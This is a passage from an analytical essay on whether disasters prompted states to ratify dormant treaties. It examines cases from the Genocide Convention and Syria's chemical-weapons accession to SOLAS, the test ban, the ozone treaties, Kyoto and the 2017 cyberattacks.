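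President Ford ended the deadlock with a compromise. He kept the government's legal position but renounced the use of herbicides and riot control agents in war as a matter of national policy, except in a few defensive situations where they could save lives. The Senate approved the protocol on 16 December 1974. The Office of the Historian quotes Ford as saying at the signing in January 1975 that the United States had always observed the protocol's principles. American troops had left Vietnam by then, so the concession restricted the military much less than it would have in 1970. The United States deposited its ratification on 10 April 1975, according to the dates printed with an official copy of the protocol.

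There is little evidence that the sheep deaths mattered much. The editorial shows that people at the time connected Dugway with the protocol, but not that Nixon did. Nobody died in the accident, and joining the protocol would not have prevented it, because the treaty bans using these weapons in war, not testing them. The dispute over Vietnam is a better explanation, but it lasted for years and was not a single incident. The legal change was also smaller than the fifty-year wait suggests. According to NTI, the ban on first use had become part of customary international law by 1943, so the United States was already bound by the protocol's main rule, much as every state was already bound not to shoot down airliners.

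The Genocide Convention had a far more persistent campaign behind it. The United States signed it on 11 December 1948, and Truman sent it to the Senate the following June. Senate Majority Leader Robert Dole (1986), in *Genocide Convention*, said that six of the seven presidents since then had asked the Senate to approve it. Conservative senators blocked it for decades, arguing that it would weaken American sovereignty and constitutional rights. The Congressional Research Service (1985) lists more specific worries, such as whether the United States would have to extradite citizens accused of genocide and whether the International Court of Justice would gain compulsory jurisdiction. Senator William Proxmire made more than 3,300 speeches in favour of ratification, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Proxmire Honored for Struggle to Outlaw Genocide in the U.S* (1988).

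In the spring of 1985, President Reagan announced that he would visit a military cemetery at Bitburg in West Germany, where members of the Nazi SS were buried alongside other soldiers. He went despite an outcry. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says that he fully supported the convention when he returned, which makes Bitburg sound like the turning point.

But Reagan had already endorsed the convention on 5 September 1984, months before the controversy. He did so just before a speech to B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organisation, and two months before a presidential election. JTA's *Behind the Headlines an Epitaph for the Holocaust Victims* credits the endorsement with ending the Senate's inertia. JTA's *Incoming Senate Expected to Be Bound to Ratify Genocide Convention* explains that supporters tried to get a vote that autumn, but Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents could have blocked it by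 proposing many amendments. The Senate instead voted 87 to 2 for a resolution that endorsed the convention's principles and promised to speed up ratification in 1985. In July 1985, two months after the cemetery visit, the Congressional Research Service still traced the Senate's recent activity to Reagan's announcement of the previous September.

Proxmire expected Bitburg to help. In JTA's *Senate Unit Expected to Approve Genocide Convention*, he called the planned visit a "terrible blunder" and suggested it might turn some senators against a reservation proposed by Senator Richard Lugar. (A reservation is a condition that limits what a state agrees to when it joins a treaty.) His prediction was wrong. When the Senate approved the convention by 83 votes to 11 on 19 February 1986, it added conditions that weakened American power to use the treaty against others. Proxmire accepted them reluctantly.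 The vote also came later than the Senate had promised before Bitburg was in the news.

The Senate's consent depended on a law making genocide a crime in the United States, and Congress did not pass one until October 1988. Reagan signed it on 4 November (Reagan Library, 1988), and the United States ratified the convention that year. Bitburg may have made Reagan more willing to push for the treaty, and it made the treaty more awkward to oppose. But Proxmire's campaign and the 1984 endorsement had already brought the convention close to a vote, and the Senate would very probably have approved it at about the same time without the controversy.

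### Coercion

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to bomb it. Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. On 12 September, Syria notified the UN that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and on 14 September it deposited its accession, according to the *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2013) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty. The United States and Russia agreed that day on a plan for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons, according to a United Nations timeline (2013). The convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October.

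Few decisions to join a treaty have as clear a cause as Syria's. The OPCW had been calling on Syria to join for several years without an official response, according to SAnews' *Syria officially becomes member of OPCW* (2013). No government department had spent years adjusting the country's laws, as Turkey's labour ministry had, and no senator had made thousands of speeches in favour of joining. Syria joined within 24 days of the attack. Without the attack and the threat that followed, it would almost certainly have stayed out of the treaty.

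Still, Syria's accession is only a borderline case of incident-driven ratification. Syria had never signed the convention, so it had no ratification to complete. The treaty was dormant only in the sense that an important state had stayed out, while 189 others had joined. The threat of being bombed also seems to have influenced Syria more than the attack itself. Reports of smaller chemical attacks earlier in 2013 had not led Syria to join, and its government was accused of carrying out the Ghouta attack, so it had no reason to want protection from a repeat.

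Under article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state was made to conclude it by a threat of force that violates the UN Charter. Syria might have argued that its consent was invalid because the Security Council had not authorised the threatened American air strikes, but it never did. President Bashar al-Assad said that he was responding to Russia's proposal and not to American threats, and on 27 September the Security Council endorsed the plan and made it binding on Syria. States rarely use this argument, perhaps because a government that makes it has to admit that it gave in.

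### Joining and complying

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 other countries had finished destroying them. Syria would probably not have given up these chemicals without joining the convention, but its forces continued to use chemical weapons. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded in 2017 that the government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. The OPCW's own investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out several other attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

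Syria's membership did give other states more ways to respond. The OPCW could send inspectors under a treaty that Syria had accepted, and in April 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspections did not stop the attacks already described, and the suspension came after all of them. A threat can get a government to sign a treaty and hand over the weapons it declares, but the threat has to remain credible for years to affect what the government does afterwards.

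The labour conventions also show a gap between joining and complying, though a much less deliberate one. The union federation IndustriALL warns in *Bangladesh's roadmap is stalling* (2026) that "ratification is not protection". It reports that 1,190 workers died in workplace accidents in 2025, up from 905 the year before, and that the authorities acted on only 11 of 42 reported cases of anti-union discrimination and unfair labour practices. These figures show how much the country had to improve, but not whether the new conventions work, because Bangladesh ratified them near the end of 2025 and they did not bind it until November 2026. The government has since made some of the necessary changes. According to Reform Tracker's *Ratification and implementation of relevant OSH conventions* (2026), a labour law passed on 10 April 2026 includes safety provisions in line with Nos. 155 and 187 and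 gives workers the right to refuse dangerous work.

It is unclear whether joining the mining convention required Turkey to change anything. Özer told the committee that Turkish law already met the convention's standards. If so, ratifying it earlier would not have prevented Soma, because the disaster happened under that law. An opposition member, Osman Korutürk, argued that the losses would probably have been less severe if Turkey had joined in time and applied the convention. Alaboyun's evidence suggests that Turkey's rules were too vague. When his inquiry asked why people had not taken a precaution, they usually answered that the regulations did not require it. Turkey had followed the EU's approach, which leaves many details to the mine operator, whereas the American regulations for coal mines ran to about 600 pages. The United States had begun writing its rules after an explosion killed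 78 miners in West Virginia in 1968.

The way the industry worked was another obstacle. Hilgert, in *The ILO's Safety and Health in Mines Convention*, says that Soma "provided impetus" for ratification but leaves open whether the treaty will become an empty promise. He draws on a study by the ILO and a Turkish research institute, which found that the energy ministry both licensed mines and was responsible for keeping electricity cheap and plentiful, so it had an incentive to accept more risk. The labour ministry had no part in checking a mine's safety before it was licensed. Some private companies were paid by output to run state-owned coal fields, which encouraged them to produce as much as they could. Turkey could ratify the convention without changing any of this. At the end of 2015, nine months after ratification, the study was still recommending that mines pass a safety assessment before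 being licensed.

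## Disasters that brought no ratification, and the conditions that separate the cases

Soma and Ghouta led governments to act within months. Other incidents produced a treaty that hardly any states ratified, or brought no new ratifications of an existing one. A few dormant treaties entered into force without any incident.

### The *Titanic* and the First World War

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and in November 1913 delegates from thirteen countries met in London to agree on safety rules for merchant ships. They signed a convention on 20 January 1914. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, the convention required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone on board and continuous radio watches on first- and second-class ships, and it set up a patrol to warn of icebergs.

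War broke out in Europe that summer. Only five of the thirteen countries ratified: Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Britain deposited its ratification on 30 December 1914 with a note in which the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, reserved the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915 but never did, and IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* gives the war as the reason.

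The ratifications mostly fit that explanation, since four of the five countries that ratified were neutral. But the United States, also neutral until 1917, did not. Some governments may also have felt less need for the treaty because they had already put similar rules into national law. Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* mentions Britain, France, the United States and Scandinavia as having done so. A second conference met in 1929. Its convention kept the basic fire safety rules of 1914 and entered into force in 1933, 21 years after the sinking.

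### Nuclear tests and a list of 44 states

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. It enters into force only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. According to *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), 35 of them have done so. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Before the treaty was adopted, India objected to this rule as unprecedented and complained that the nuclear powers were not committing to a date for disarmament.

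India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the test ban treaty. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999, seventeen months after the South Asian tests, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Countries other than the nine whose ratification is still missing have kept joining, and Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the total to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

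A nuclear test is an unusual incident because a government carries it out on purpose, knowing what the treaty says. It can also make the states that still need to ratify less willing to do so. Pakistan responded to India's tests within weeks by holding its own.

Even if a test shocked governments into reconsidering, the requirement that all nine states ratify would be a severe obstacle. If an incident gave each state a 90% chance of ratifying, and each decided independently, the chance that all nine would ratify would be about 39%. If each had a 50% chance, the treaty would enter into force after about one in 500 such incidents. Real governments watch one another, so one ratification could persuade others, but each government could just as easily wait for its rivals to go first.

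Governments have asked the nine states to ratify the treaty, and have held conferences on bringing it into force about every two years since 1999. More than 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a joint declaration urging all nine to ratify "without further delay".

Testing has nearly stopped all the same. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told the General Assembly that there had been fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the treaty, and the restraint may not last. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

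### Two liability treaties

After the Baia Mare spill, European governments negotiated a protocol on compensation for industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes. They adopted it in Kyiv on 21 May 2003, and 22 states signed it that day. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists 24 signatories but only one party, Hungary, which ratified in June 2004. The protocol needs sixteen parties to enter into force, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on civil liability and compensation for damage* gives no date for its entry into force.

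The entry threshold doesn't explain this failure, because no state has a veto and there are eight more signatories than the threshold requires. A better explanation is that upstream and downstream states have different interests. A liability treaty makes companies pay for damage they cause across a border. A downstream country such as Hungary, which the Baia Mare cyanide reached, has a lot to gain from that, while an upstream country such as Romania mostly takes on costs. The European Union also passed its own environmental liability directive in 2004, which may have made the protocol look unnecessary to many signatories. But neither record includes the governments' reasons, so both explanations are guesses.

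Until very recently, the convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) would have been one of the failures. It covers spills of chemicals, liquefied gases and other dangerous cargo from ships, and compensates victims partly from a fund that importers of the cargo pay into. Governments adopted it in 1996. To ratify it, a country had to report how much of this cargo its ports received, and Maritime Review explains that many countries had no workable way of collecting the figures. In 2010, governments adopted a protocol to clarify the reporting rules and made reporting a condition of ratification.

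The container ship *X-Press Pearl* caught fire off Sri Lanka in May 2021 and sank on 2 June. It was carrying 1,486 containers, 81 of them holding dangerous goods (Bolas 2023, *X-PRESS PEARL*). Bolas presented the accident at a workshop on the HNS convention two years later, so people who wanted the treaty in force clearly saw its relevance. Sri Lanka has still not joined the convention. Neither has India, though LiveLaw's *Stalled Seas* uses two more recent shipping accidents to argue that it should.

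The HNS Convention met its conditions for entry into force in 2026, for other reasons. It required twelve states, four of them with at least 2 million tons of shipping each, and 40 million tonnes of relevant cargo between them. According to IOPC Funds' *Entry into force of the 2010 HNS Convention in sight* (2026), Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their papers together on 14 April, which brought the number of states to twelve. The last cargo reports arrived by 29 May and showed 49.5 million tonnes. Finland became the thirteenth state in June. IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026) gives the date of entry into force as 29 November 2027, more than 31 years after the original text.

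These five governments had told the IMO's assembly in November 2025 that they would coordinate their ratifications "to ensure a level playing field" (IMO and IOPC Funds, *Facilitation of the entry into force and harmonized interpretation*, 2026). If Belgium had ratified alone, importers in Antwerp would have faced reporting duties, and eventually fees, that importers in Rotterdam did not. Ratifying together removed that disadvantage. IMO (2026) also mentions the growing volume of chemicals and alternative fuels carried by sea, which makes the treaty more useful than it was in 1996.

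The tanker pollution treaty, MARPOL, met its threshold for entry into force within about four and a half years of its revision, while the hazardous cargo treaty, HNS, took sixteen. The MARPOL protocol postponed the difficult chemical rules until after entry into force, but the HNS protocol kept the cargo reports and required them before entry into force. *The HNS Convention* (International Chamber of Shipping, 2026) attributes governments' continued slowness after 2010 to the work of setting up these reports.

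### Treaties that moved without an incident

Summits prompted states to ratify the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as accidents had prompted them to ratify other nuclear treaties. The convention originally covered material in international transit, and the amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and to material that countries use, store and transport at home. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the amendment before it could enter into force. Nicaragua became the 102nd to do so on 8 April 2016, and the amendment entered into force on 8 May, when the convention had 152 parties, according to IAEA (2016).

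*Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (Davenport, 2016) traces the campaign for ratification through the nuclear security summits that President Obama began in 2010. Leaders called for ratification at the first three, and in 2012 they set a target of entry into force by the end of 2014, which they missed by sixteen months. Azerbaijan, New Zealand and Pakistan ratified in the weeks before the last summit, in 2016. An approaching summit seems to have worked like the reporting deadline in resolution 1373, because leaders do not want to arrive with a promise unkept. The United States promised in 2010 to ratify but did not do so until July 2015.

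The pace of ratification supports this account. The White House's *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* (2016) counts 78 ratifications after April 2009, which leaves about 24 for the nearly four years before that. The rate rose from about six a year to about eleven. At the earlier rate, the amendment would have reached 102 ratifications in about 2021.

Holgate, in *Nuclear Security Summits International Atomic Energy Agency*, also credits the summits. The White House's *Fact Sheet Prague Nuclear Agenda* (2017) says the amendment entered into force because the administration secured the last sixteen ratifications. Holgate worked on the summits as an American official, and the White House was praising its own record, so both had reasons to be generous. Some of the acceleration might have happened anyway, as the first parliaments to receive the amendment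 finished with it. Fear of terrorism after 2001 was also part of the background to the summits, but governments were not responding to a particular theft or attack.

The Hong Kong convention on ship recycling, which the IMO adopted in 2009, took sixteen years to enter into force. It needed fifteen states with 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, and those states had to have yards able to recycle ships equal to 3% of their combined fleet each year. A state with many ships and no yards could therefore make the recycling requirement harder to meet by joining.

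Suppose, for example, that the members have 500 million tons of shipping and recycle 16 million tons a year, or 3.2% of the total. If a state with 200 million tons and no recycling yards joins, the share drops to 2.3%, which is too low. If a country whose yards recycle 8 million tons a year then joins, the share rises to 3.4%.

Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers in the world, reportedly stayed out for this reason. A commentator gave this explanation at a 2019 conference, according to Lloyd's Register's *Bangladesh puts sub-continent on notice* (2023). Liberia and Bangladesh, which has one of the largest recycling industries, both joined on 26 June 2023. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) puts the resulting totals at 22 states, 45.81% of world tonnage and a recycling share of 3.31%. The convention entered into force two years later.

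Bangladesh had been planning to ratify the convention since at least 2018, when a law set a five-year timetable. Norway had been funding a project to improve the country's ship recycling yards since 2015, at a cost of about $4 million. In 2023 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, urged Bangladesh to join and said he would consider helping with a waste treatment facility. Yard owners still expected to spend 400–500 million taka (roughly $4–5 million) per yard, according to The Business Standard's *Bangladesh to ratify Hong Kong convention for safe ship recycling this year* (2023), and asked for cheap loans. Officials hoped that safer yards would attract more ships from rich countries.

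Workers do die in these yards. Lloyd's Register mentions a man who fell to his death from a tanker in 2018 and another who was severely injured the year before, but it doesn't cite either accident in explaining why Bangladesh joined. By the time the convention entered into force, Pakistan, another large recycler, had also joined, and the members accounted for 57.15% of world tonnage, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* (2025).

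### Six conditions and twenty cases

The histories suggest six conditions that might make an incident more likely to lead to ratification:

- Text: when the incident happens, governments already have a finished text that they can ratify as it stands.
- Cause: the conduct that the treaty governs clearly caused the harm.
- State: a pivotal state, or the one state whose absence matters, suffers the harm or the shame.
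- Cost: joining is cheap, or somebody can remove the main cost.
- Request: an international institution asks states to ratify.
- Time: the policy window lasts longer than the domestic procedure for ratifying.

In the table, "driven" means the incident very probably caused the ratification or brought it forward by a meaningful amount. "Doubtful" means ratification followed, but other causes explain it at least as well. For the time condition, the table treats the policy window, the period in which Birkland looks for effects, as lasting about two years. A dash means the question does not arise. For example, the time condition would fail by definition in cases with no effect.

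| Treaty and incident | Result | Text | Cause | State | Cost | Request | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear compensation (Japan), Fukushima 2011 | Driven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| MARPOL, tanker accidents 1976–77 | Driven | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Tokyo Convention, hijackings 1968–69 | Driven | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Terrorist financing, 11 September 2001 | Driven | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
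| Mine safety (Turkey), Soma 2014 | Driven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical weapons (Syria), Ghouta 2013 | Driven | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Article 3 bis, Cuban attack 1996 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical weapons (Japan), Tokyo subway 1995 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Geneva Protocol (US), Dugway 1968 | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No |
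| Genocide Convention (US), Bitburg 1985 | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No |
| Labour conventions (Bangladesh), Rana Plaza 2013 | Doubtful | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Safety at sea 1914, *Titanic* 1912 | No effect | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Test ban, tests of 1998–2017 | No effect | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | – |
| Kyiv Protocol, Baia Mare 2000 | No effect | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | – |
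| Industrial accidents, Baia Mare 2000 | No effect | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | – |
| Hazardous cargo, *X-Press Pearl* 2021 | No effect | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | – |
| Article 3 bis, Iranian airliner 1988 | No effect | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | – |
| Nuclear material amendment, 2016 | No incident | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hong Kong Convention, 2023 | No incident | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
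| Hazardous cargo, 2026 | No incident | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |

For the *Titanic* and the Kyiv Protocol, "no effect" means that the incident led to a new treaty but not to enough ratifications to bring it into force.

MARPOL shows that a finished text is not necessary for an incident to lead to ratification, because governments had to rewrite the treaty before enough of them would ratify it. Still, writing a text takes time. Governments needed five months to write the notification convention after Chernobyl, 21 months for the *Titanic* convention and 40 months for the Kyiv Protocol, and only the first of these entered into force. Quick drafting doesn't guarantee that a treaty will take effect soon, since governments wrote Article 3 bis in eight months and then took more than fourteen years to bring it into force.

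Every incident-driven case had a clear cause, so this is the condition most likely to be necessary. The six cases with no effect also had a clear cause, so the condition doesn't separate them from the successes. This is partly because of how people choose examples, since hardly anyone connects a disaster with a treaty on another subject. The two incidents with the weakest connection to their treaties, the sheep deaths at Dugway and Reagan's visit to Bitburg, had little visible influence on ratification, as one would expect if a clear cause mattered.

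Harm to a pivotal state is the condition that best separates the disasters that led to ratification from those that didn't. Japan, Turkey and Syria were all directly involved in the disasters that led them to join, while none of the cases with no effect fully meets the condition. But a treaty that needs only a set number of ratifications can enter into force without it, as the terrorist financing convention did when it met its threshold without the United States. The condition looks much more important for a treaty with a weighted threshold, though MARPOL leaves some doubt, because the countries with big ship registers that it needed were not necessarily the ones with oil on their beaches. The test ban treaty needs every state on a named list to ratify, so even if harm to one holdout led it to join, eight others would still have to be persuaded.

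Syria is the one incident-driven case in which joining remained a heavy burden. It had to give up its declared chemical weapons, but the threat of air strikes made refusing look worse. In the other five cases, joining demanded little or had been made easier. The 1978 conference postponed the chemical rules, and the Security Council required states to adopt terrorist financing laws whether or not they joined the treaty. Heavy burdens helped to block the test ban and, for years, the hazardous cargo treaty. Without a threat like the one Syria faced, states may well join only if the burden is bearable.

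International requests to ratify a treaty are so common that they barely help predict whether a state will ratify. Turkey is the best evidence that they aren't necessary, since the documented pressure there came from unions, opposition politicians and parliament's own inquiry. Repeated requests to ratify the test ban have achieved little where states have strong reasons to refuse. Requests seem to help more when something else comes with them, such as the reporting deadline in resolution 1373, the summits on nuclear material or Norway's money for Bangladeshi shipyards.

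A window that outlasts the domestic procedure is helpful but not necessary either, as Japan and MARPOL show.

Meeting several of the conditions doesn't guarantee ratification. The industrial accidents convention had a finished text and a clear link to the Baia Mare spill, and joining would have required little of many countries, but ratifications did not speed up. One reason may be that none of the states that had yet to ratify had much influence over whether the treaty worked.

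### How long the incident-driven cases took

The time from incident to deposit ranges from 24 days to nearly six years. Ratification is often the last stage of a process that began much earlier, so the table also gives the first step that committed a government or an international body to act.

| Case | First committing step | Time after incident | Decisive deposit | Time after incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
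| Syria, chemical weapons | Notice of provisional application | 22 days | 14 September 2013 | 24 days |
| Terrorist financing | Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 11 March 2002 | 6 months |
| Turkey, mine safety | Bill sent to parliament | 4 months | 23 March 2015 | 10 months |
| Tokyo Convention | Treaty sent to the US Senate | 9 months | 5 September 1969 | 20 months |
| Japan, nuclear compensation | Reported government decision | Under 12 months | 15 January 2015 | 3 years 10 months |
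| MARPOL | Protocol adopted | 14 months | By October 1982 | Up to 5 years 10 months |

The times for the Tokyo Convention are counted from January 1968, the start of the year in which hijackings surged. The times for MARPOL are counted from December 1976, when the *Argo Merchant* ran aground. Turkey's final date is the date the ILO registered its ratification.

The median time to deposit is about fifteen months. Only Syria joined within a month, about as long as public interest in gun laws lasts after an American mass shooting. Four of the six cases fall within Birkland's two-year window, while Japan and MARPOL fall well outside it.

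The first committing step came much sooner, after a median of about six months and a maximum of fourteen. These early commitments probably explain how ratifications can come years after newspapers have lost interest, as MARPOL's did. They matter a good deal for a country with a slow ratification process. In the United States, for example, few treaties would complete the process within two years if the government started only after the incident.

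An early step can still fail, as it did with the *Titanic* convention. After a ratification, it is also easy to pick out an early decision that seems to have caused it, so these shorter intervals are less reliable than the deposit dates.

### The limits of a small sample

Six conditions, each either met or not, can combine in 64 ways. Twenty cases, many of them similar, are too few to estimate how much each condition adds to the chance of ratification, or whether a low cost matters more when a pivotal state has suffered the harm.

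All six incident-driven cases had a clear cause, but six cases are too few to show that such cases nearly always do. If they were a random sample, the share of such cases without a clear cause could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. With a share that high, six cases in a row would all have a clear cause about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05).

These cases are far from a random sample, because histories of treaties are more likely to mention disasters that preceded a ratification. The cases also overlap, since Baia Mare, Article 3 bis and the Chemical Weapons Convention each appear twice. The 11 September attacks were so exceptional that we might learn little from them about smaller incidents.

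The entries in the table are also judgements, and knowing the outcome can influence them. Someone who knows that Turkey ratified the mining convention may judge its cost to be low, but might have judged the same cost prohibitive if Turkey had not ratified. In a better test, researchers would score each treaty's cost and each state's exposure before learning which states had ratified.

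## Harm that is spread out or has no known author

In all six cases where incidents led states to ratify, the harm had a known date, and most governments soon agreed on its cause. Many serious harms lack a date or an agreed cause. Mercury builds up in fish for decades, so the harm has no single date. A computer virus can shut down hospitals on a known date, but the public may not know for months who released it.

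Diffuse harm consists of many small or gradual losses rather than a single event. When attribution fails, there is an event, but nobody knows who or what caused it, or governments disagree about the cause. Investigators can eventually establish the cause of an event. But with diffuse harm such as mercury pollution, a minister would have no disaster to respond to even if scientists knew exactly how much every power station emitted. After a cyberattack, the policy window opens at once, but it may close before investigators establish who was responsible.

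### Who did it and who answers for it

Factual attribution establishes what caused a harm and who did it, while legal attribution establishes whether a state is responsible for it. Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own army, police and ministries, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the acts of private people mainly if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed and trained, because it had not controlled those operations. Investigators could therefore prove which hackers wrote a virus and still have no legal case against the government that sheltered them.

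A state can also be legally responsible when nobody knows who did the damage. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. The same court never established who had laid the mines, but it found Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

Governments rarely need a legal finding of responsibility before they ratify a treaty. Turkey joined the mining convention before the trial over the Soma disaster began. Identifying the culprit matters more when other states want to coerce it, as they did with Syria. The United States published its assessment blaming the Syrian government nine days after the Ghouta attack.

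### The ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy this ozone slowly, invisibly and worldwide.

On 16 May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third or more. The hole had grown gradually over years, but its discovery was sudden and had a specific date, so the discovery could serve as an incident.

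Governments had adopted the first ozone treaty eight weeks before the discovery, so the discovery cannot have caused it. ECOLEX's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* dates the treaty's adoption to 22 March 1985 and its entry into force to 22 September 1988. The convention committed states to cooperate on research, but limits on CFCs came only with the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987. The table counts ratifications of both, including the European Community's, using dates from the Dutch Treaty Database's entries for the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* and for the earlier convention.

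| Period | Vienna Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 to May 1986 | 0 | – |
| June to December 1986 | 8 | – |
| 1987 | 8 | 0 |
| January to June 1988 | 4 | 5 |
| July to December 1988 | 17 | 25 |

No state ratified the convention in the year after the discovery. The hole may still have had an effect, because governments need time to prepare and there was no earlier rate to compare with. But the big increase came more than three years after Farman's paper, and the protocol explains it better. A state could join the protocol only if it also joined the convention, and six of the seventeen that joined the convention in late 1988 deposited both ratifications on the same day.

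The discovery may have mattered more to the protocol's text, since it probably made governments more willing to accept strict limits. But the Vienna conference had already asked for talks on a CFC protocol, aiming to adopt one in 1987, so the text was not simply a response to the discovery. Governments also agreed to the limits while scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the hole. Research flights from Chile in August and September 1987 produced the strongest evidence that chlorine was to blame, but the results came out after governments had signed.

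The protocol also had a deadline. It would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if by then it had eleven ratifications, covering two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Fourteen of the thirty ratifications came in the last sixteen days of 1988, including eight on a single day from the European Community and seven of its members. The timing looks much more like a response to the deadline than to a discovery made three and a half years earlier.

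According to the United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions*, in September 2009 the two treaties became the first in the organisation's history that every state had ratified. Neither was ever properly dormant, so they are better evidence that a discovery can help produce a strong treaty than that it can revive a stalled one.

### Mercury and the long wait for a text

On 1 May 1956 doctors in Minamata, a town in southern Japan, reported an unexplained disease of the nervous system. The victims had eaten fish and shellfish contaminated with mercury from a chemical plant owned by Chisso. University researchers identified organic mercury as the likely cause in 1959, but the government did not formally accept this explanation until 1968, twelve years after the first report. The plant kept discharging organic mercury until then. In 2004, forty-eight years after the first report, Japan's Supreme Court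 held the state liable under Japanese law for failing to stop the pollution.

Coal-fired power stations and small gold mines around the world release mercury that crosses borders and accumulates in fish thousands of kilometres away, so nobody can trace a contaminated tuna to one source. By 1968 the mercury poisoning at Minamata had a clear cause, but it looked like the crime of one factory. Japan could deal with that under its own laws, so the case gave other governments no obvious reason to negotiate about coal.

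The treaty came out of a slower process. The UN Environment Programme published a global assessment of mercury in 2002, and governments agreed in 2009 to negotiate a binding treaty, after the United States dropped its opposition. They adopted the Minamata Convention in October 2013. It had the required fifty ratifications by May 2017 and entered into force that August.

The treaty entered into force sixty-one years after the disease was identified, but for the first fifty-seven of those years there was no text to ratify. Once there was one, governments brought it into force in less than four years, without a new disaster. The fairly flexible obligations may have helped. For example, countries with many small gold mines had to write a national plan but did not have to ban the use of mercury by a fixed date.

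### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

States were slow to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which was adopted in December 1997. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions, and in March 2001 it announced that it would not ratify. The remaining countries accounted for 63.9%, but only 46.5% without Russia, so the American decision gave Russia, with its 17.4%, a veto.

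Russia used its ratification of the Kyoto Protocol to bargain. In late 2001 the other governments let it count almost twice as much of the carbon absorbed by its forests toward its emissions target. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that this would help Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia deposited its ratification that November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. Russia's emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so it could meet its target without any effort and hoped to sell its surplus emission allowances.

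In the summer of 2003, while the Kyoto Protocol was waiting to enter into force, a heat wave killed tens of thousands of people, mostly in western Europe. Even if everyone had agreed that climate change caused it, the heat wave struck countries that had already ratified the protocol. The European Union had done so more than a year earlier. Russia, whose ratification was still needed, was barely affected. At a climate conference in Moscow that September, Putin joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats.

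### Two cyberattacks in 2017

WannaCry, a virus that locked computers and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017. It affected 300,000 computers in 150 countries and hit 48 trusts in Britain's National Health Service, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks*. British officials blamed North Korea in October, and the United States did so in December, seven months after the attack.

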